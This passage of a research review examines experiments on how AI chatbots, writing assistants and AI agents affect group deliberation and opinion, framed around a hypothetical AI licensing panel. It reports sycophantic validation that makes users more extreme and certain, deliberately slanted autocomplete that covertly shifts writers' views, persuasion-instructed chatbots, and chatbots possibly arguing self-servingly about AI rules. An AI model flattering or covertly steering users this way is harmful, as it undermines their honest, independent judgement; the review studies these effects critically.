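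The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and ask questions. It helped people state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It had no web search, so when someone asked for a fact, it suggested that they look it up. The written questions covered the same points without the conversation.

The researchers graded the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores, among other things, how well speakers justify their views and how they treat counterarguments. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. The 0.31 difference means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference.

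The benefit appeared in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy. In the 88 groups without opposing views, quality was similar in all three conditions. So this kind of preparation showed no sign of improving discussion in like-minded groups, where group polarization is the main worry.

The grading calls for some caution because the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, served as both coach and grader. If people carried the coach's phrasing into the discussion, the grader may have given higher scores to a style close to its own. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with human judgements of 108 messages, and report high consistency. That makes a serious distortion less likely, though Gemini 3.1 Pro also comes from Google.

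Opinions shifted in much the same way with the chatbot as with solitary reflection or the video. In all three conditions, people moved about a third of a point on a seven-point scale toward opposing facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements, and hardly moved on broadcasting. The average distance individuals moved was also similar: 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with solitary reflection and 0.79 with the video. With only about 130 people for each policy in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small push from the chatbot on one topic, but a large one seems unlikely.

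The groups differed in when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30.1 per cent of chatbot users changed their score, compared with 23.0 per cent of those who reflected alone and 17.4 per cent of those who watched the video. The video group caught up during the discussion. If members of a licensing panel prepared with chatbots, some opinions would change in private conversations that the other members never see, even if the final opinions came out the same.

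Opinions converged in every condition. During discussion, the gap between the two members furthest apart shrank by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after solitary reflection and 0.56 after the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people to reach deeper consensus, but they do not report a test of whether these three figures differ. The p-value for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the chatbot groups varied as much, the 0.19-point difference between the video and chatbot groups is about one standard error of that difference, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly a third of the time.

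The convergence figures also exclude any change in opinion during preparation. Solitary reflection left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, so those groups may have started the discussion further apart and had more room to converge. Comparing each group's spread of opinion before preparation with its spread after discussion would show whether the chatbot made final opinions more alike.

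A coach with opinions would probably behave differently. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave a balanced view. Sixteen of 27 people changed their opinion after talking to the disagreeing chatbot, compared with 9 of 27 for the agreeing one and 9 of 29 for the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced versions was significant. If people move toward the arguments of a chatbot that always disagrees, supporters and opponents of licensing will move closer together. In the earlier formula for a shared advisor, k would be negative, and the spread of opinions would shrink faster than if everyone heard the same message.

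### Message suggestions and who stays with whom

Assistants can also draft what members say to each other during discussion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) tested this in chats where people could choose whom to talk to. The main experiment had 557 participants in 60 sessions. Each session split about nine people into chat rooms of three or four to discuss whichever of seven political topics divided them most evenly. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

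A third of the sessions had no AI. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the user's opinion. In the rest, it also used the opinions of the others in the room. Users could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

To measure sorting by opinion, the researchers calculated the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room. This correlation is high when people mostly talk to those who agree with them and near zero when opinions mix at random. Over the session, it fell by 0.135 with the group-aware suggestions, a significant drop relative to sessions without AI. It did not change significantly with the individual suggestions. However, the distance between different rooms' opinions grew faster with individual suggestions than without AI.

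In every condition, about a third of participants left their room after each round, but the AI affected where they ended up. Rooms that exchanged many friendly messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. Without AI, people wrote less friendly messages the more others in their room disagreed with them, and the group-aware suggestions largely removed that decline. Friendlier messages are therefore a plausible explanation for the AI's effect, but the evidence is correlational because the experiment didn't randomly assign how friendly rooms were.

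Only 6.4 per cent of participants changed their stated opinion at any point, so the mix of opinions in each room changed mainly because people moved between rooms. This movement can make opinions seem to converge when nobody has changed their mind. For example, if a room with scores of 2, 6 and 7 loses the 2 and gains a 6, its spread falls sharply. The same can happen in an open online consultation on AI rules, where people who feel out of place can leave, but not in a licensing panel with fixed members.

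The two kinds of suggestion differed in both the information the AI had and the instructions it followed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The group-aware AI had more information about the other participants, but it was also told to find common ground and use a cooperative tone. The individual AI was told to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". An assistant given only its own user's view but writing politely might have reduced sorting just as much.

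Huq and colleagues tested part of this in May 2026 with 20 more sessions, in which 154 people got no AI suggestions, only a standing written reminder to acknowledge others' points and find common ground. Their messages became slightly friendlier, but sorting did not fall. This suggests that asking people for a cooperative tone is not enough and that they need help producing it. However, the new sessions took place at least nine months after the main experiment, so people were not randomly assigned between the two.

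The AI wrote 45 per cent of the messages in the individual condition and 37 per cent in the group-aware one, and participants made no changes to 96 per cent of the suggestions they sent. More than 70 per cent of participants used the AI for fewer than half of their messages, but heavy users sent more messages. If two members of a five-person licensing panel relied on an assistant this heavily, one model's sentences could fill much of the record even if the other three members wrote everything themselves.

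### AI agents as members

AI agents that join a group as members add text to the discussion whether or not anyone asks for help. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how many of a group's 24 members were agents. The members played a naming game for 40 rounds, in random pairs that changed each round. Both partners described the same abstract shape, a tangram, in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. Humans earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many agents there were.

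Agreement in the table is the average similarity in meaning between all members' final descriptions, on a scale where identical descriptions score 1.

| AI agents | Humans | Agreement | Change from all-human group | Pairs with one human and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 46% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 52% |
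| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 39% |

Chen and colleagues interpret this as three regimes. When there are only a few agents, they adapt to the humans and help them agree. When agents make up a third or a half of the group, neither side fully adapts to the other, and agreement falls. At 75 per cent, agreement recovers, but the group settles on the agents' wording. The group's shared vocabulary included words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, but consisted of words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18.

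Part of this pattern arises because the score averages agreement over all pairs. If humans and agents describe the shape differently, mixed pairs lower the score even when the humans agree with each other as well as ever. Mixed pairs are most common in the middle of the range. When 75 per cent of the group are agents, more than half of all pairs consist of two agents and only 5 per cent of two humans, so the recovery is weak evidence that the humans agreed among themselves. The scoring method can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was lower with 8 agents than with 12. The humans also adapted to the agents. When agents made up at least one third of the group, the humans moved significantly further toward the agents' original wording than the agents moved toward the humans'.

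A bigger problem is that the study had only one group at each level. Chen and colleagues calculated their p-values as if the members were independent observations, but 24 people who spend 40 rounds copying each other are closer to a single observation. The thresholds between the regimes therefore rest on only five groups. When the researchers repeated the 33.3 per cent condition with a smaller version of the model, agreement was 0.725, about the same as with 75 per cent agents. The share of agents is evidently not enough to predict how well a group will agree.

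### Why people moved toward the agents

One model wrote all the agents' descriptions, so before any interaction these were much more similar to each other than the humans' were. In the first 20 rounds, agents also borrowed significantly less of their partners' wording than humans did. Someone who met a new partner in every round would therefore keep hearing nearly the same geometric description from agents that seemed to be separate individuals.

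Further tests at the 33.3 per cent level support this account, though each again used only one group. Agents told to keep their own wording lowered agreement by 9.6 per cent compared with agents without this instruction, and had more influence over which ideas the group settled on. The smaller model kept to one description less consistently, and the humans in its group converged more easily.

Participants also tended to conform to the group's wording. After the game, they looked at nine of their past rounds and rated how willing they would be to adopt their partner's description. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered willingness by 0.46 points on a five-point scale, while a description close to the group's average wording raised it. The more agents there were, the closer the average wording was to theirs. In the group with 18 agents, the six humans were more willing to adopt descriptions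 they thought came from an AI than ones they thought came from a person, yet they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did with theirs. Six people are too few to establish this, but a similar result on a policy panel would be worrying, because members would be going along with a shared text they don't particularly like.

The human participants only had to name tangram shapes. They had little reason to care whether a shape was called a sitting rabbit or two triangles and a square, and they were paid for matching, so copying the most common description was a sensible strategy. This doesn't imply that people would copy an opinion on whether frontier models should need a licence. The participants also came from universities in China and had to write in English, which may have made them quicker to borrow phrases. The result applies most directly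 to vocabulary. If several agents on a panel all describe a licence as "red tape", or all as a "safety check", the human members might pick up the phrase before they have argued about the policy.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, measured opinions instead of wording. In a chat with three GPT-4o agents, 127 people each discussed one factual question and one question of value. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In a third condition, the agents began with the same two-to-one split, but the two supporters later switched sides.

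On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions fastest and furthest, and quickly made them more confident. When the agents switched sides one after the other, confidence rose later but the increase lasted, as if the growing agreement were new evidence. On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Since the three agents were the same model, their agreement provided little more evidence than a single agent's opinion, so the increased confidence looks like correlation neglect. But people who faced three opponents also read more opposing arguments and no supporting ones, so unanimity alone can't explain the effect. Some participants noticed that the agents sounded scripted, inferred that they were working together and held their original view more firmly.

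This suggests that agents that agree with one another would influence a licensing panel's estimates, such as how long a licence would delay a release, more than its judgements about how much delay is acceptable. Panels with more agents than humans are plausible, since Anthis and colleagues had one person deliberate about AI safety policy with four agents.

Groups that are half AI can reach more agreement than all-human groups. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a grid of 25 positions. At each position, a person or an AI chose the neighbouring statement that the group would most likely accept and rewrote it, and a new participant then took over. They coded every statement as −1, 0 or 1 and calculated the variance, which started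 near 1. After eight rounds, the variance was 0.45 in all-human groups and 0.20 in groups that were half AI.

In the mixed network, statements denying the link disappeared, so the apparently healthy agreement was also a shift to one side. It is unclear whether the AI caused either result, because the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They ran an all-AI network 21 times, and the confidence interval they report implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If human and mixed networks are as variable, a gap of 0.25 between two runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

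Differences in measurement may also explain part of the conflict with Chen and colleagues. Under Gaubert's coding, someone who writes "studies link red meat to cancer" agrees completely with someone who writes "I think too much steak is bad for you", but a score based on similar wording would be lower. Gaubert and colleagues also asked participants to express what the group would accept, which encourages convergence. When they asked the agents in the all-AI networks for their own opinions, the final variance was 0.57 instead of 0.36.

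### Sharing, and what changed along with it

An experiment that isolated the effect of sharing a source would give every group member a private assistant with the same job, instructions and average quality of advice. It would vary only whether the assistants draw on one source or several. The table shows how the main comparisons differ from this design.

| Experiment | Main comparison | What changed along with it |
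|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | One facilitator per group or one per member | Who saw each message, and what the AI knew about other members |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, written questions or video | Whether there was an AI at all |
| Huq and colleagues | Suggestions based on one member's view or on everyone's | Whether the AI's tone was firm or cooperative |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of agents among 24 members | The number of humans |
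| Lee and Lee | Three opposing agents or one | The number of opposing arguments |

In each of these experiments, all the AIs that a group used at one time ran on the same model. So none of them compares groups that share one model with groups whose members use different models, which is the comparison that matters most to a panel deciding whether its members may all use one chatbot. Córdova and colleagues come closest, because their AI facilitators had the same three jobs whether they delivered help publicly or privately. The two conditions tied on correct decisions, which suggests that how the help is delivered matters less than having it at all.

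The effect of the AI's role is easier to separate from the effect of its message. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which groups spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. In some groups, a bot added arguments that nobody had raised, at two, five and eight minutes. The bot always did the same job, but it was presented as an ordinary participant called Alex, as a moderator, or openly as an AI in either role. It broadened the range of arguments even when its label disclosed that it was an AI. The same method would work for testing the effect of shared advice. Researchers could write a pool of equally good answers about licensing, then give all three members of some groups the same answer and each member of other groups a different one.

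## Experiments in which individuals consult the same AI

In some experiments, hundreds or thousands of people each talk to an AI alone and answer the same survey before and after. Because they never meet, they can't copy one another or count an argument more than once because several people repeat it. Any change in the average or spread of opinion, beyond what a comparison group shows, therefore comes from the AI. Each person also counts as a separate observation, so researchers can detect changes too small to show up in a study of a few dozen groups. This design resembles a licensing panel between meetings, when each member consults the chatbot at home.

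### Discussing policy proposals with a chatbot

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each rated several proposals on one of 12 policy topics from 0 to 10, before and after chatting with one of six AI models. Each model came from a different company: Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4), DeepSeek (V3.1), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), Meta (Llama 4 Scout), OpenAI (GPT-5) and xAI (Grok 4). A random three quarters of participants discussed their topic, while the rest talked about travel. In the policy conversations, which lasted ten minutes on average, the researchers told the models only to hide their name and maker. Participants could edit a prewritten first message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner.

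All 65 proposals in *DeliberationBench* came from earlier deliberative polls. Of these, 36 came from the Meta Community Forum, a 2023 poll on generative AI. They concern chatbot design, such as whether a chatbot may seem as human as possible without telling the user, or whether it may draw on the user's online activity. None of these 36 is about testing, licensing or release. The other 29 deal with US taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

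Ratings of the AI proposals moved by an average of 1.30 points, compared with 0.94 for the other proposals. This fits Sunstein's observation that opinions move most on unfamiliar questions. However, 1.30 is the average size of individual changes in either direction, so the net shift could be much smaller. It also includes the random variation that occurs whenever people answer a question twice. Almost the same share of people said the conversation had changed their views on the AI proposals (43.8 per cent) as on the others (44.0 per cent). Some of the extra movement on AI may therefore be due to unsettled answers rather than persuasion.

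The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the average change in the original poll. The two changes tended to go in the same direction, both for the AI proposals (p = 0.01) and for the other proposals (p = 0.02). Conversations about travel did not show this pattern, so talking to a chatbot doesn't by itself explain it. The pattern also held within political parties and among people with similar initial attitudes.

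Hewitt and colleagues use the polls as a standard for legitimate influence, reasoning that people can accept a poll's procedure as fair without agreeing on what the outcome should be. The chatbots did fairly well by this standard, but it has limits. Someone still has to choose what goes into a poll's briefing, and a chatbot could in principle give better information than the poll did. Even when a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as a poll, it may change minds in a different way.

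The chatbots may also have made self-serving arguments about the AI proposals, since they were discussing rules for products like themselves. Comparison with the travel conversations can't rule this out, because those conversations didn't cover the rules. The match with the poll is more reassuring, because the poll's participants could learn from briefings, experts and one another.

### One model or six

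The experiments with groups did not compare people who share a model with people who use different ones. Hewitt and colleagues came close by randomly assigning participants to models. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference between the models' effects on opinion for any topic. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and gave GPT-5 lower scores on most questions, but the two had similar effects on opinion.

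With about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences between models. But modest differences would hardly affect the spread of opinion. If the opinions of any one model's users end up with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the models' average effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation across users of all the models would be the square root of 3² + 0.3², or about 3.015.

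Requiring panellists to use different chatbots would therefore do very little to preserve differences of opinion, though it could reduce the influence of mistakes that only one model makes.

### Why opinions spread out

Average opinion followed the same pattern as in the polls, but disagreement did not. The table shows the changes in points on the 0-to-10 scale.

| | Chatbot conversations | Deliberative polls |
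|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, AI proposals | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Standard deviation, other proposals | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The rise in spread after the chatbot conversations was statistically significant on its own (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel conversations was not (p = 0.07), so the evidence for a small effect is only suggestive. The polls also probably reduced disagreement by less than it appears. If the initial standard deviation was about 3 points, a fall of 0.13 points is an 8.5 per cent fall in variance. In the metaverse poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed, variance fell by 6.8 per cent on the median question among people who merely took the survey twice.

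Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot is more likely than a person from the other side to agree with its user, but they note that their analysis does not confirm this. If the chatbots had exaggerated what each user already believed, Democrats and Republicans should have moved apart wherever they disagreed, but the gap between them hardly changed. This test is weak because many of the proposals about chatbots do not divide the parties.

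Conlon and Schwardmann ran a stronger test. They asked 1,510 Americans which way they were leaning on decisions such as how much money to give a stranger, or how strongly to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10 per cent inflation. For each decision, participants then had no chat, consulted an ordinary chatbot, or consulted one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

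The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62 per cent of the arguments it raised, but the gap between the two camps' choices still shrank by about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the arguments were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without a chat. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to push the camps apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot's sycophancy was typical.

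Sycophancy works against convergence, but at ordinary levels it was too weak to produce divergence. It could be stronger in political conversations, especially when users ask for help exploring their own views. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly studied economic decisions, many involving real money. They also measured the gap between two camps, which can shrink while the overall spread grows if people within each camp move further apart.

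A simpler explanation for Hewitt and colleagues' result may be that people heard different arguments. One person asks a chatbot about privacy and another asks about loneliness, so their opinions move in different directions. Such changes widen the spread of opinion even if they are unrelated to what people believed at the start. With an initial standard deviation of 3 points, unrelated changes with a standard deviation of 0.8 would raise it to 3.1. A standard deviation of 0.8 is modest compared with the average individual change of 1.30 on the AI proposals. Researchers could check this explanation by coding the transcripts to see which arguments each person heard.

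### Writing with a biased assistant

A shared AI can also pull people toward one position without discussing it with them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested this using autocomplete, with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could press tab to accept each one. Others wrote unaided or read a list of the AI's arguments beforehand.

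People who received the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. On the licensing panel's scale, this would be a little over one point. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. The suggestions also shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

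The second experiment involved 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. Again their opinions moved toward the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Most considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them immediately afterwards did not reduce the shift.

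In the simulation by Tsirtsis and colleagues, AI edits influenced readers. These experiments show that the writers' own opinions can change too. If all members of a licensing panel draft their submissions with the same slanted assistant, the panel's average opinion could shift before anyone reads the drafts. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same possibility for whole populations.

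That would be steering, but not necessarily convergence, because all the members could move by the same amount. However, the researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided, so an ordinary assistant would probably have a smaller effect. They also measured opinions soon after the writing task, and nobody knows how long the shift lasts.

### When warnings help

Other experiments found that warnings do weaken persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, either GPT-4.1 on housing policy or Grok 4.5 on one of 15 other political topics. Some first read a short message explaining that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may select information to support one side.

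The main estimate is that the warning cut opinion change by 48 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 37 to 60. The warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI, and adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The size of the benefit is less certain than the interval suggests, because it depends on how the two studies are combined. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the pooled reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of that. Both methods still show a clear benefit.

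*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of the 2,144 participants held one of these beliefs. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. With this warning, 22.1 per cent of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4 per cent without it.

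Transcripts suggest why. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, instead of ignoring the chatbot. Autocomplete probably differs because users can object to a chatbot's claims, while an autocomplete suggestion appears as the possible next words of their own essay. Williams-Ceci and colleagues propose several mechanisms that don't depend on trusting the AI. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find that one side's arguments now come to mind more easily.

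Differences between the experiments might also explain the contrast. A 28 per cent reduction in a shift of half a point is 0.14 points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment with 1,097 people divided among several conditions. The topics and the wording of the warnings differed as well. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same warning and the same slanted arguments, presented to some people in a conversation and to others as writing suggestions.

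A warning notice on a licensing panel's chatbot might make members more critical when they question the chatbot but have little effect when they draft with it. The notice would also have a drawback, because in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment ChatGPT argued for the expert consensus and the warning made people less willing to accept it.

One side may also distrust the advisor more than the other. Suppose supporters of licensing start at 8, opponents start at 3 and a shared advisor recommends 7. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.4, the gap between the camps shrinks from 5 points to 3. If only the opponents believe the chatbot is biased against them, and they give its advice 28 per cent less weight, the gap shrinks to 3.4. Warning the whole panel in the same neutral words would be fairer than leaving members to rely on rumours about which side the chatbot favours.

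### Sycophancy, extremity and certainty

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can make opinions more extreme comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 1,083 participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used an ordinary version, some a version instructed to validate their views, and some a version instructed to question them. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

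*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. A questioning chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The ordinary version did not significantly increase extremity. A second experiment, using GPT-5, extended the tests to abortion, immigration and health care.

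The third experiment separated facts from flattery, which had varied together in most earlier work. It had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). When the chatbots supplied facts, people who used the validating version ended up more extreme than those who used the questioning one. When the chatbots did not supply facts, the experiment detected no difference between the two versions' effects on extremity. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

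Conlon and Schwardmann's data fit the persuasive-arguments account of group polarization well. The share of arguments that supported the user predicted the gap between camps better than agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. A chatbot with a cold, formal tone could therefore still make a licensing panel more extreme if it mostly gave each member arguments for their own side.

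Ordinary chatbots may make people more certain without making their positions more extreme. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people using an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, although most never found the rule. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that their ordinary chatbot made people more certain of their choices, but it reduced errors on questions with correct answers, so some of the extra certainty was justified. Their more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but apparently improved accuracy less.

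Panellists who become more certain after consulting an AI may find it harder to compromise at their next meeting. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal disputes, with 1,604 participants. Those who got sycophantic answers felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship than those who got answers that did not simply take their side. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person. Policy disagreements are less personal, but a panellist who hasn't heard why colleagues object has little reason to offer them a compromise.

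Users may not notice when a chatbot is sycophantic, so asking panellists whether theirs seemed balanced would be a poor test of whether it was. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, while they saw the questioning ones as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people considered their more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people dislike both contradiction and too much flattery.

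### Socratic questions

An AI can also make people's opinions more moderate without presenting the other side. Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, tested what he calls Socratic dialogue in two experiments with 5,000 participants. The AI asked people to set out the arguments supporting their view and, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), added no outside information.

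The first experiment concerned gun restrictions based on mental health. People with extreme positions became more moderate after Socratic dialogue than after reflective writing, AI help with managing emotions or AI grammar correction. The second compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification requirements. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

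This is surprising because Brauer and colleagues found in experiments that people who repeatedly state their view in a group become more extreme. The difference may be that someone alone with a chatbot can discover a weak argument without losing face in front of allies. Enríquez analyzed the transcripts and found that people considered more alternative perspectives, but their arguments did not improve. He did not find that people felt less in control of their opinions.

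The effect was largest for abortion, where the parties already had more common ground, and among people who had low confidence, readily followed political leaders or rarely talked to the other party. Only part of the effect remained a month later, and there was little effect on issues that people had not discussed. Members of an AI policy panel may be more confident and better informed than the people it affected most.

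Exercises of this kind do not always work better with an AI. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own position, either with a chatbot or in a solitary essay. On the whole, the AI versions did not produce warmer feelings toward opponents than the essays did, and the results depended on the design of the dialogue. Li and colleagues' reflective chatbot, which also asked questions, shifted average opinion no more than a video did. Enríquez's effect appears among people with extreme views, so an average over all participants could hide a similar effect.

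*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* suggests that encouraging humility may matter more than supplying better arguments, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Enríquez showed that questions can moderate opinions without new facts, and Rathje and colleagues showed that one-sided facts can make opinions more extreme. Neither compared questions with a balanced set of facts. A panel could reasonably use both, for example by giving members the same briefing and then having a chatbot question them about it.

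### What decides between convergence and divergence

A shared chatbot can move people's opinions further apart if most of the arguments it gives each person support their own side, but a simple majority is evidently not enough. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that opposing arguments influence people more because people are more likely to have overlooked them.

Their two chatbots allow a rough estimate of the tipping point beyond which the camps should move apart. The gap between the camps shrank by 0.22 standard deviations when the supportive share was 62 per cent, but by only 0.03 when it was 77 per cent. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 80 per cent, where the sycophancy multiplier k in the earlier model would equal 1. The results suggest that a few good objections can offset a lot of agreement, but the 80 per cent figure should not be treated as a safety threshold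 for policy advice because it comes from short conversations about mostly economic decisions.

A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user asks. "Help me make the case for licences" is likely to get a one-sided answer from almost any chatbot, whereas "What would persuade me that I'm wrong?" is likely to get arguments against the user's view. A panel's organisers could give all members the same opening questions, including one that asks for the best objections to their view. This would make convergence more likely, but it would also expose everyone to the same omissions and slant.

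### What private conversations leave out

The most visible difference in Hewitt and colleagues' comparison is that the partisan gap narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, where Democrats and Republicans met, but did not narrow when people talked to chatbots. Meeting opponents could explain this, but so could the polls' briefings and experts, or the fact that they took far longer than the ten-minute chatbot conversations. A fairer test would give people the same materials and time, then randomly assign them to talk to a chatbot or to each other.

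The commentary in Communications of the ACM argues that isolated interaction with a machine should not count as deliberation. Participants in these experiments rated proposals that someone else had written, so they could not offer to exempt small developers in return for stricter tests of large models. Nobody had to explain their position to someone who would be worse off under it. If a chatbot left out an important fact, no other participant could supply it.

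Meeting as a group would also bring back social pressure and correlation neglect, so private experiments can't show whether discussion would correct the AI's influence or amplify it. The licensing panel would have more arguments to consider if the same chatbot gave each member different ones, provided they were all still willing to listen to each other.

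## Experiments on AI policy questions

Few experiments have had people deliberate with an AI about AI policy. Hewitt and colleagues' participants discussed rules for chatbots, and Li and colleagues included police use of facial recognition among their topics. Anthis and colleagues' work is closer to what a licensing panel does, because all three of their experiments concern AI safety. They tested AI representatives, which they call pluralistic agents, in text discussions among five participants. After every round, a separate AI called the Policy Writer redrafted the policy.

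### Why the researchers switched to budgets

In the first experiment, language models played every role, including the people the agents represented. Each group of five agents wrote three to ten rules for AI swarms, in which many AI agents work together with little human direction. The Policy Writer could end a discussion from round 5 to round 20, once it judged that another round would change nothing. It ended all 1,000 discussions at round 5.

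The groups' policies had a lot in common. In 916 of them, humans had to approve some kinds of action, while only 35 included protections for agents that report a problem. Before the discussion, each simulated person had named the one rule they most wanted. Afterwards, 90 per cent found that rule in their own group's policy, but 69 per cent also found it in the policy of a group that had never heard from them, so most would have got it without a representative.

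A group can easily agree on a list of rules. With five members and room for ten rules, the Policy Writer can include everyone's favourite without anyone giving anything up. A licensing panel can't satisfy everyone when some members want compulsory licences and others want none.

Anthis and colleagues therefore had later groups divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that an extra point for one had to come from another. For AI in biological research, the priorities were accountability (making developers responsible when others use their AI to create bioweapons), freedom for scientists, medical innovation, and tight restrictions. The cybersecurity priorities included company liability and certification, which are also close to licensing. The other four topics were deepfakes, the economy, education, and privacy.

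Some of these priorities are hard to interpret as spending. For example, it is unclear what a government would buy with the 20 per cent set aside for scientists' freedom from red tape. The percentages probably reflect how much people care about each aim more than how they would spend public money.

### Who gains influence

The researchers measured an agent's influence with their budget similarity score, which is 100 minus half the total difference between the budget its person wanted and the group's final budget. Here is an invented example for biological research.

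| Priority | Person's budget (%) | Group's budget (%) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Freedom | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Innovation | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Restrictions | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The differences add up to 30, and half of that is 15, so the similarity is 85. The formula halves the sum because every point that moves counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A score of 85 means 15 per cent of the money went somewhere other than where the person wanted it.

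The second experiment also used simulated people. The researchers started 6,000 deliberations and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied message length, cooperativeness, whether the agent argued from emotion or logic, whether it stated the person's numbers, its place in the speaking order, and the model it ran on. They then ran another 6,000 deliberations using only Google's Gemini models as representatives. The table gives effect sizes from the Gemini-only deliberations. The figures in the first two rows are the published rates multiplied by the full range the researchers tested.

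| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the person's percentages | 2.5 |
| Exaggerating the person's percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first in each round | 1.8 |
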